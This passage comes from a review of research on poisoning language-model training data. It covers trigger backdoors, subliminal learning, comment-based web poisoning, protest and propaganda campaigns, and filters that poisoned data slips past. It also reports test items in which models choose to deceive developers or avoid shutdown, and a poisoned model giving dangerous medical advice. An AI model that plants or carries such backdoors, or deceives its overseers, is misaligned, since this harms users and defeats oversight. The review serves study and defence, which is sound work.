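B and A are narrow matrices, the rank r is their width, and α sets the size of the correction. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a correction of rank 8 has 64,000 values to learn, compared with 16 million in the full matrix. Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning in three open models when they used LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights. Subliminal learning also required an optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into weight changes) that scales the change to each weight separately. With a simpler optimiser, very large changes to a few weights drowned out the faint signal in the numbers.

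Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, take such results as a sign that the effect is fragile. They found that it was strongest at intermediate ranks, which varied by animal (8 for cats and 64 for eagles), and that it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one experiment, Qwen named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

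They also found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, one of the three models in which Blank and colleagues reported it. The two studies otherwise agree on most of the facts. Even if the effect is an artefact of LoRA, it isn't harmless, because so many people fine-tune with LoRA. Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works, so it is unclear whether those results depended on LoRA too.

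A poisoner using this route would need to know which model the victim started from, which is easy to find out when the victim built on a published one. The attack would also depend on the victim's choice of rank and on users' conversations beginning much like the training examples, neither of which the poisoner would usually control.

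## How much poisoned data is enough, and what clean data changes

When an attacker can supply only some of the training examples, the outcome depends on how many are poisoned and on how the clean ones affect training. In some experiments the clean examples weakened the effect of the poisoned ones, in others they made almost no difference, and in a few the poisoned examples hardly worked without them.

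### The 250-document result

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker would need more poisoned documents to maintain that share, which would seem to make large models harder targets. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share. Unlike most work on emergent misalignment, their study simulated a deliberate attacker.

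The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using a training budget efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

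The researchers used poisoned data to teach models to write gibberish, which is not a character trait. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and turned into random tokens after a trigger. To test whether a model had learned to do the same, they measured perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. They took a rise of 50 after the trigger to mean that the text had visibly degraded.

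The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The attack may still have worked on the largest model because larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

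The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests, for example, can be measured only after later training has taught the model to refuse them. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the planted behaviours as low-stakes and the backdoors as simple. It is not known whether complex behaviour needs more documents, but it probably does in at least some cases, because a model can produce random tokens without using what it has learned, while expressing contempt for people takes coherent sentences that fit the conversation. The figure of 250 documents is therefore not an estimate of how many it would take to plant a trait.

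Souly and colleagues tried two other behaviours, with similar results. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

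When GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned to switch languages, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success across the same hundredfold range of dataset sizes. The learning rate mattered more than dataset size. With 1,000 examples in total, 20 poisoned ones were enough at the highest learning rate, compared with 90 at the lowest. An attacker who doesn't control the training settings therefore can't know the required number in advance.

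Clean training after the poisoning weakened these backdoors, though the researchers did not test this on the gibberish backdoor. In Pythia, the language backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps, and its rate of decline depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. In Llama, when all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean fine-tuning brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

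Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked faster. About 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's backdoor to below 30%, and similar training almost eliminated Pythia's. But a defender can choose such examples only if they know what the attacker planted. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives the full training of a commercial chatbot.

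### Teaching a model what AI systems are like

None of these backdoors' triggers appeared in the clean data, so nothing in that data contradicted what the model learned about them. An attacker would find it harder to make a model hostile to everyone, because the model also learns from a great deal of text in which nobody is hostile. The nearest test of this in pretraining is *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), a study of accidental harm. It investigated whether models behave badly because their training text is full of AI systems that behave badly.

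The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text (midtraining). They left this text unaltered for one model and filtered out most discussion of AI for another. For other models, they added artificial documents, such as news articles, research papers and film summaries, in which an AI system faced a high-stakes decision and made either the aligned or the misaligned choice. In the main versions, these documents made up about 1% of the text throughout.

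To measure the effect, Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 questions with the help of Claude Opus 4.5. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of which might involve deceiving developers or avoiding a shutdown. Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles about AI safety, and the artificial documents covered their situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and tested whether any effect spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

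The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 2.15 million conversations and trained them on more than 250,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before and after this training. The last column is for models instructed in a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Change to the pretraining text | Article questions, before | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after |
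|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned AI added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Misaligned AI added after midtraining | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding text about misaligned AI throughout training raised the rate by only six points on the article questions and did not affect the textbook questions. Adding it late in training had a much larger effect, which extended to the textbook questions, even though the late versions used about 500 million tokens of synthetic text instead of 5.5 billion. This suggests that when an attacker adds such text could matter more than how much they add.

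The later training reversed the order of two models, leaving the one trained on text about misaligned AI throughout less misaligned than the one trained on unaltered text. Tice and colleagues suggest that plenty of early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. The late additions left a lasting increase of eight or nine points. A full training run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so each condition had only one model, and chance may account for some of these differences.

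Even the late additions used roughly 1,200 times as much text as the 250-document experiment, whose poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Tice and colleagues did not look for the smallest amount that would work. They found that misalignment usually approached its final level early in midtraining, so less might be enough, but they leave whether a fixed amount suffices to future work. They also point out that someone who wanted a misaligned model would have simpler ways to get one.

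The documents' resemblance to the questions probably mattered too. In another experiment, the researchers added classic novels rewritten to include a good-natured AI companion, which reduced misaligned choices much less than the documents about specific high-stakes decisions did. If harmful text works the same way, stories about evil robots would help an attacker less than descriptions of the exact behaviour the attacker wants.

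Choosing to deceive a developer in a two-option question does not by itself show that a model has a nasty character, so Tice and colleagues also used TRAIT, a personality test with about 8,000 multiple-choice questions. It covers the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism (manipulating people for one's own ends), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's importance) and psychopathy (callousness towards others). In one question, a person asks whether it is all right to destroy someone's business in revenge. A model scores higher on psychopathy if it suggests spreading rumours rather than talking to the other person.

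Before the later training, the model trained on documents about aligned AI scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than either the unaltered model or the model trained on documents about misaligned AI. The filtered model scored higher than the unaltered one, probably because it had learned little about how an AI system should behave and answered closer to chance. The models differed only slightly on the test's five ordinary traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness.

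Later training removed most of the effect on the dark traits. Psychopathy scores were still raised in both the unaltered model and the one trained on misaligned documents, which gives little reason to blame the added documents, and the researchers call the result inconclusive. The study shows that pretraining text can change a model's choices in situations resembling that text, but not that it can give a finished chatbot a dark personality.

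### When poison needs clean data

In the experiments described so far, clean data either had no effect on the attack or weakened it. But Clarke and colleagues found cases in which the attack needed clean data to work. They call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy strengthens it.

Their main experiment added a trigger to subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model, Qwen3-8B, to answer everything in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The same model without the instruction continued lists for other users. The lists contained no German. A student fine-tuned on 5,000 of the teacher's lists never answered in German. When the same 5,000 lists were mixed with 100,000 clean ones, the student answered in German 72.0% of the time for Michael and never for anyone else.

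The extra training steps that come with a larger training set do not explain the result. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps produced no German, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced a rate of at most 4.0%. When the researchers fixed the total at 30,000 lists, the rate was zero if all were clean or all were poisoned, and it peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned. A second set of runs reached only 36.7% with that mixture, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

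The bird-name experiment, in which archaic names induce a 19th-century persona, gave a similar result without a teacher model. With 600 poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B showed the persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users received current bird names raised this to 71.9%. The language model that judged the answers was lenient. A person checked 220 answers from a second model, Gemma, that the judge had counted as showing the persona, and found a coherent persona in only 55.5%. A stricter rater accepted 27.5% of a smaller sample. The true rate is probably well below 71.9%, but the judge rarely found the persona in answers to other users, so leniency alone can't explain the rise.

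The experiment most relevant to harmful behaviour used an inoculation prompt, which requests bad behaviour during training in order to prevent it later. The poisoned examples paired such a prompt with answers that gamed a scoring rule. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt. Every training set had 970 examples.

When all 970 training examples were poisoned, the model trained on them gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only 194 were poisoned and the rest were clean, the rate was 15.7%. In one of the worst answers, the model told a user whose niece might have swallowed a button battery to wait and not call anyone. Under the ordinary assistant prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5%. A developer who fine-tuned a test model on only the suspicious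 examples could easily conclude that they were almost harmless.

The effect seems to require both a trigger and clean data that resembles the poison. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the number lists, the rate of German answers fell to zero in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had exceeded 90%. The rate also fell to zero when all the clean number lists were replaced with general instructions and answers. In the inoculation experiment, general instructions had a weaker effect than similar tasks (9.7% misaligned answers compared with 15.7%), and mathematics problems had no effect.

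The attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B learned nothing from 400 poisoned ones but answered Michael in German 18.0% of the time after training on 500. The minimum appears to depend on the batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each change to its weights. With 500 poisoned lists, the effect weakened once the average batch contained fewer than one poisoned list. This can't be a general rule, because 250 poisoned documents worked in the largest pretraining runs, where very few batches could have contained one.

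These experiments used two small open models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and most used Michael as the trigger. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining or the full fine-tuning of larger models. They planted the trait deliberately and also controlled the clean data, whereas an attacker would have to rely on the victim's data containing suitable examples. That is plausible if the poison imitates a common task.

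### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues offer a statistical explanation. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing lists of numbers) and the trigger (Michael) always occur together, so the examples don't establish which of them goes with German. Tying German to the task takes a smaller change to the model, because the task is present in every part of an example while the trigger is a single name. A student that learns this link uses little German in ordinary conversation, which doesn't involve lists of numbers. The clean examples contain the task without the trait, so the trigger becomes the better explanation for it.

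Suppose that each poisoned example carries an amount θ of the trait. The student attributes b_task of it to the task and b_trig to the trigger. Leaving out random noise, the model assumes that training minimises

n_p(θ − b_task − b_trig)² + q n_c b_task² + a b_task² + c b_trig².

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples, and the second is the error on the clean ones. The last two are a penalty for moving away from the original model. The symbols are:

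- **n_p and n_c**, the numbers of poisoned and clean examples.
- **q**, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical apart from the trigger).
- **a and c**, the penalties for tying the trait to the task and to the trigger, expressed as numbers of examples. They act like a extra examples with only the task and c with only the trigger, none of which shows the trait. Because the task is the easier explanation, a is much smaller than c.

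At the minimum, (a + q n_c) b_task equals c b_trig. Clean data therefore makes it costlier to credit the task, and the credit moves to the trigger. The trigger's share of the trait, L = b_trig/θ, works out as

L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)).

L is the fraction of the trait that the student shows in ordinary conversation when the trigger is present. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. Adding perfectly matched clean examples (q = 1) raises L to about 0.63 with 5,000 of them and 0.76 with 100,000, but L can never exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 0.77 here. Adding unrelated clean examples (q = 0) leaves L at 0.03, however many there are. Without clean data, L is still 0.03 even with 100,000 poisoned examples.

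Measurements of the students' internal activity fit this account. In a student trained only on poisoned lists, activity had moved slightly towards German for every name, but not enough to change its answers. In a student trained on the mixture, activity had moved about six times as far for Michael and hardly at all for other names.

The formula reproduces the shape of the results better than their details. It implies that poison alone never works, but Gemma learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones. It also predicts that the best mixture is half poisoned when q is 1. The clean lists differed little from the poisoned ones except in the name, so q should have been close to 1, yet the peak came at 30% to 35%. The values of a and c are illustrative, so nobody can use the formula to calculate how much poison a real attack would need.

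### When clean data weakens poison

In one experiment by Clarke and colleagues, clean data suppressed misalignment except when a trigger was present. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, after which 19% to 25% of its answers to other questions were misaligned. Adding 30,000 ordinary instructions and answers to the training data reduced this to between 3% and 6%, about the original model's rate. When they added a trigger to the poisoned examples and used the same clean data, misaligned answers were just as rare without the trigger but made up 49% to 54% of answers with it.

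That trigger was a system prompt telling the model to be malicious, so its wording may explain part of the high rate. In runs with 6,000 poisoned examples and a meaningless tag as the trigger, the rate was 39% to 44% with the tag and at most 3.6% without it. The clean data had removed the misalignment from ordinary conversations, but it remained when the trigger was present, even though the clean data did not resemble financial advice. Close resemblance is therefore needed only when the poisoned data can't cause misalignment on its own.

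The same distinction explains an earlier result on subliminal learning, which Clarke and colleagues attribute to Simon Schrodi and co-workers. When a quarter of the data came from a teacher without the trait, the trait almost failed to pass to the student. Ordinary subliminal learning has no trigger to separate the clean lists from the very similar poisoned ones, so the clean lists pull the student back towards its original behaviour. When a name is attached to the poisoned lists, the same kind of clean data has the opposite effect.

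Jan Betley and co-workers trained a model on 90 poisoned examples that paired a persona with a trigger. The model adopted the persona even without the trigger when trained on these examples alone, but only with the trigger when they were mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The poisoned examples were enough to teach the persona, and the clean data made it easier to miss.

Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr poisoned the human preference ratings used in reinforcement learning to plant a backdoor activated by a trigger. According to Clarke and colleagues, the backdoor failed when less than about 5% of the ratings were poisoned. The clean ratings were of the same general kind as the poisoned ones. The percentage alone doesn't show whether the attack failed because there were too many clean ratings or too few poisoned ones. The poisoned ratings also acted only indirectly, by training a second model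 that supplied the rewards, so the number of poisoned examples that works in fine-tuning may not apply.

The 250-document result does fit the regression formula. Those documents had a trigger, and apart from the gibberish they were ordinary text, like billions of tokens in the clean data. With that much similar clean data, the formula's last term becomes negligible and L depends only on the number of poisoned examples, which is the pattern Souly and colleagues found. This explanation is a conjecture, since neither paper makes the argument and the formula describes fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Testing it would require planting the same trait at both stages.

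The order of training matters as well. Clarke and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned examples, so the student could learn from the contrast throughout training. In experiments where Souly and colleagues trained on clean data after the poisoned data, the backdoors weakened, most quickly when the clean examples directly opposed the planted behaviour.

An attacker would therefore probably need much more poisoned data to plant a psychological trait that appears with everyone than one that appears only in response to a trigger. Souly and colleagues mention that the trigger could be a writing style shared by people from one social or economic group. A model poisoned this way might treat that group with contempt and everyone else politely, and the polite examples in its training data could help it tell them apart. None of these studies tested such an attack.

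## Poisoning outside the laboratory

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers put the poisoned examples into the training set themselves. An outsider has no access to the training set and has to find another way to get material into it, and the material then has to change the model. A chatbot can also repeat a false claim that it has just found through a web search, so a false answer does not prove that someone has poisoned the model, although news reports often present it as proof.

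### Planting text in training data

Pretraining text comes mostly from crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk. Common Crawl, a public archive of these copies, accounts for 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, a large open training set. Anyone who controls a crawled page can change what a crawler copies on its next visit, and gaining control can be cheap. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier calculation that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large image datasets for about $60 by buying expired web addresses that the datasets still pointed to.

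Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, considered an attacker who only posts comments on other people's web pages. The attacker does not know which pages a crawler will copy and has no access to the developer's code, data or model, but can automatically post many comments and test them on filtering software that some developers have published.

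The chance that a comment on a randomly chosen page ends up in the training set is the product of three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

The first number is the share of 181,857 Common Crawl pages on which the researchers detected comments. They replaced existing comments in the archived copies with planted ones averaging about 38 words, and posted nothing on real websites. Software that strips menus and other clutter from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The pages then went through Dolma 3's filters. Only 28.8% passed the rules on matters such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the tests for English, and 47.1% of those passed a quality check.

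At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents, the number that planted a gibberish backdoor in the earlier pretraining experiments. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post far fewer comments. Other assumptions favour the attacker. In a separate count, only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account, and a saved copy of a page does not show whether the site blocks automated posting. Graf and colleagues also tested only one set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. The estimate shows that this kind of attack is possible, but the true probability could be several times higher or lower.

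The filters did not single out the planted text. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate for pages with planted comments. Having GPT-4.1 revise the planted comments over several rounds in response to the filters' decisions helped little. Advertisements were useless for this kind of attack because crawlers rarely capture their text. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl.

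Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues simulated this with GPT-4o-mini. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, while random characters survived in 1.2%, so rewriting would probably break the gibberish backdoor. In another test, they planted harmful answers with a nonsense word as the trigger. The answers survived in 70% of documents and the trigger in 6.7%. Rewriting seems better at removing a trigger than the behaviour it was meant to switch on. A cruel remark in fluent English might also survive, though rewriting it in an encyclopaedic tone could remove the cruelty.

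### What the planted text did to models

To measure the effect on models, Graf and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes on data that included question-and-answer pairs favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then fine-tuned each model on clean conversations and safety examples. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's chosen company than to the same answer with the names swapped. An unbiased model would do so about half the time. The table gives the increase in this rate, in percentage points, over a model of the same size trained without poison.

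| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.001% poison, after | 0.1% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.1% poison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

With 0.1% of the data poisoned, models of every size shifted by about 20 points, but fine-tuning removed most of the shift, especially in the larger models. The planted pairs were formatted as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily catch. When the researchers left out the speaker labels, the largest model showed no effect after fine-tuning.

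When 0.001% of the training data was poisoned, the effect before fine-tuning grew with the size of the model. The largest model was trained on about 520,000 poisoned tokens and the smallest on about 26,000, which fits the earlier finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

A preference for Boeing is closer to a false belief than to a character trait, and 1.3 billion parameters is very small for a language model in 2026. The poison in each experiment came from only 40 short pairs, so the models must have processed the same sentences many times. On this evidence, comments can bias a freshly pretrained model, but an attacker who wanted the bias to reach users would have to make it persist through fine-tuning.

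### The protest campaign of 2026

Some people have tried to poison training data openly, as a protest. In January 2026, an anonymous group launched Poison Fountain, which offers website owners links to hide in their pages. The links lead crawlers to an endless supply of faulty computer code. The group writes on its website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", according to Futurism. The claim that its members work for major American AI companies comes from a single anonymous source who spoke to The Register.

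Poison Fountain's organisers hope that models trained on bad code will work badly. Their stated aims do not concern how a model treats people. Nightshade, a tool artists use to alter their pictures so that image generators learn the wrong thing from them, also targets the quality of a model's output rather than how it treats people.

Zhang and colleagues traced the output of Poison Fountain and of two "tarpits", programs that waste a crawler's time by trapping it in a maze of generated pages. They found 564 distinct documents from such tools in Common Crawl. One page from Nepenthes, a tarpit released in 2025, had also entered FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset. Protesters' material has therefore entered real training data, though the numbers found are small.

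The researchers also checked whether standard filters would stop it. Of the Poison Fountain code samples they examined, 66.5% contained invented facts, misused programming tools or broken logic. Yet 93.6% of the service's code passed the public filters developed for StarCoder2, a code-writing model, compared with 95.0% of real code. Only 16.4% of tarpit text passed filtering, but a trivial change of punctuation raised the figure to 91.9%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the filters check a document's format but not whether its content is correct.

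Training on faulty code might make a model behave harmfully as well as lower the quality of its output, since fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code led it to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Poison Fountain seems less likely to have this effect, because its samples would be mixed with a vast amount of working code during pretraining, and broken logic looks more like incompetence than an intent to harm.

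The campaign is small for the attention it attracts. Zhang and colleagues searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and identified 3,312 that proposed, shared or discussed a concrete action against AI. Only 151 of these concerned data poisoning. The researchers separately counted image-altering tools such as Nightshade, which were far more popular in the communities devoted to arguing about AI. Across a wider group of nine tools, 57 threads contained a claim that someone had used one.

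Another group, the Reddit forum r/PoisonAI, tries to make AI systems repeat false claims. In June 2026, its members posted a made-up story that Donald Trump had died of rabies after his vice-president bit him, and the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary reported the death as true. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) says the language model absorbed the story. Exame's *Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário* (2026) gives a better explanation from the security specialist Teddy Ferdinand, who says the assistant retrieved Reddit posts and a fake local news site and summarised them without judging their reliability. The model itself may have been working correctly.

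A technology journalist invented a hot-dog-eating championship on his personal website and ranked himself first among reporters. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. They had almost certainly found the page through search, since developers do not retrain and release their models overnight, although Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* presents this as a case of poisoned training data. False search results can do real damage, but they leave the model's weights unchanged, and the false answer disappears once the page is removed.

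### The Pravda network

The largest suspected attempt to influence training data comes from Russia. In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network, now usually called the Pravda network, of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. Investigators later counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024. They concluded that it was apparently meant mainly to flood the training data of language models, a tactic they called "LLM grooming", because it seemed to make little effort to attract human readers.

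*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a model for European languages, accepts this account and cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their responses. But an audit of chatbots cannot by itself show that training was the cause, because a chatbot that searches the web before answering can repeat a Pravda article that its model never trained on.

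Maxim Alyukov and co-workers argued for this other explanation in the *HKS Misinformation Review* in 2025. They argued that chatbots cite the network mainly when a question concerns something few reliable outlets have covered, so propaganda fills the gap in the search results. An overall percentage of false answers does not distinguish between the two explanations, but more specific tests could. If training is responsible, a model should repeat the claims even with web search switched off, and models trained after the network began publishing should repeat them more often than earlier ones. If gaps in search results are responsible, the false answers should occur mostly on obscure questions and largely disappear without search.

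Both sides are arguing about facts, such as whether a chatbot will repeat an invented story about Ukraine. The developers of TildeOpen also worried about attitudes. They feared that a model would learn hostility to gay people and approval of military aggression from Russian web text, which is lopsided on these subjects because Russian law punishes favourable speech about gay people and public opposition to the war. Contempt for a group of people is much closer to a psychological behaviour than repeating a false news story is. But the imbalance the developers describe results from censorship of people, and it would not count as poisoning if nobody intended it to affect AI systems.

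They responded by removing the network's sites from all their data and filtering Russian text on these topics more strictly. They have not yet tested whether this changed the model's behaviour and warn that the model may still produce some propaganda.

### Tay

The oldest and best-known case of outsiders targeting a system's character is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot with the manner of a young internet user. Microsoft released it on Twitter and two messaging services in March 2016. CNN (2016) reported that in less than a day, Tay was praising Hitler and wishing death on feminists. Users had discovered that it would repeat anything they wrote after the words "repeat after me", and some found ways to make it agree with hateful statements. Microsoft withdrew Tay and blamed a "coordinated attack".

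Users wanted to make Tay hateful and got it to say hateful things in public, but this does not establish that they gave it a hateful disposition, as people often claim. Tay did pick up language from conversations, and a lasting change of that kind would fit the definition of data poisoning. Repeating a sentence on request, however, involves no learning. PCWorld reports that the Microsoft executive who apologised did not explain how the attack worked, and it cites only what "many believe" for the idea that Tay added the phrases to its own vocabulary. Without knowing how often Tay was abusive in new conversations with people who had not provoked it, we cannot separate the two explanations.

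None of these cases is a documented example of a deployed model acquiring a lasting harmful disposition through deliberate poisoning. Tay is the closest, and the later campaigns had other aims. The lack of a documented example is only weak evidence that nobody has done it. The protesters announced themselves and the propagandists published under their own web addresses, but someone who had planted a trait behind a trigger would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

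### Suppliers and legal duties

An attacker may do better to target a data supplier than the open web. TildeOpen's developers, for example, used datasets compiled by other organisations instead of crawling the web themselves, and they acknowledge relying on those organisations to have respected copyright owners' wishes. A developer who uses a supplier's data will also take in any poison the supplier missed. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* suggests that specialised systems in hospitals and banks are more attractive targets than the big chatbots, because they often learn from narrower datasets with fewer security checks. The article gives no example of such an attack.

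Developers also obtain finished models and training environments from others. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, scans uploaded files for malware and leaked passwords, according to its documentation. Such scans look for dangerous code, so they would miss a planted disposition, which is stored in the model's weights. Prime Intellect, an AI company, opened a similar public hub for reinforcement learning environments in 2025. The attack on web agents, in which planted web content corrupted a teacher model's recordings, shows why an environment's content deserves as much scrutiny as its software.

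Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, the safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to tampering with pre-trained components, such as a model bought or downloaded from someone else. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts. The dates follow changes that took effect in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Popularity alone does not make a general-purpose chatbot high-risk, so Article 15 would not by itself oblige its developer to check for a planted trait.

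## Screening data and environments before training

If developers remove poisoned examples before training, they don't have to repair the model afterwards. To find those examples, they need something that distinguishes them from clean ones, either in their content, in the record of where they came from, or in how a model responds to them.

### Filters and model judges

The simplest filters search for banned words, or for words that are much more common in the suspect data than in ordinary text. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score new ones, and the developer discards every example that scores above a chosen threshold. A model judge is a general language model that receives an example and a description of what to look for.

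These methods work well when the harm is visible. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) mixed equal amounts of good and bad advice and scored it with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful requests and answers. A random piece of bad advice had a 99.98% chance of scoring as more harmful than a random piece of good advice.

When poison is rare, even a very accurate filter flags mostly clean documents. Suppose 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags about 248 poisoned documents and 100,000 clean ones, so an investigator trying to trace the attacker would have to read about 400 clean documents for every poisoned one. But a developer who discards everything the filter flags removes all but two or three of the poisoned documents and loses only about 0.1% of the data.

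A less accurate filter might also be enough. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents created a backdoor and 100 did not, so catching 60% of the 250 would have left only 100, which is too few. An attacker can respond by planting more documents, but would need to plant 25,000 to get 250 past a filter that catches 99%.

False alarms are tolerable in pretraining, where data is plentiful. They do more harm in fine-tuning, where a dataset may have only a few thousand examples and the filter may remove the ones the developer most needs. When Boisvert and colleagues screened customer-service records, one guardrail model flagged half of the clean ones. A filter for cruelty would also remove a disproportionate share of novels, court reports and history.

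It isn't always clear what a filter should look for. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified internal features that, when strengthened, made four open models give misaligned answers. They then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model derived from them did. A filter that removed every such story could therefore discard a lot of harmless text and still miss the examples that cause misalignment in fine-tuning. The experiment does not show how the stories affect models in pretraining.

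### Poison that looks harmless

An attacker can design poisoned data to pass these filters. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to keep its answers short. The teacher answered requests from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 training examples. The researchers then discarded any answer that referred to the target or that a model judge found at all approving of it. The remaining answers, such as "A software intermediary" as an explanation of an API, appeared to teach only brevity.

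Students fine-tuned on these answers still came to name the target as their favourite, even when the teacher and student were from different model families, where subliminal learning from lists of numbers usually fails.

Draganov and colleagues first checked that their filters could stop older attacks. A word-frequency filter and a model judge each caught every poisoned example in a conventional backdoor dataset. When told about the attack, the judge also caught every example in two datasets of innocent-looking facts that change a model's behaviour, while the word-frequency filter caught only one of the two datasets. Against Phantom Transfer, neither filter caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about as often as they flagged clean data.

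The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target when asked 50 questions about its favourites, after training on the data left by each defence. For comparison, the researchers also removed 10% of the examples at random. The informed judge knew the target and the method of attack. The classifier was trained on poisoned examples aimed at the same four targets. In the paraphrasing defence, another model rewrote every answer in the training data.

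| Target | Random removal | Informed judge | Poison classifier | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 34% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 56% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 0% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 36% | 52% |

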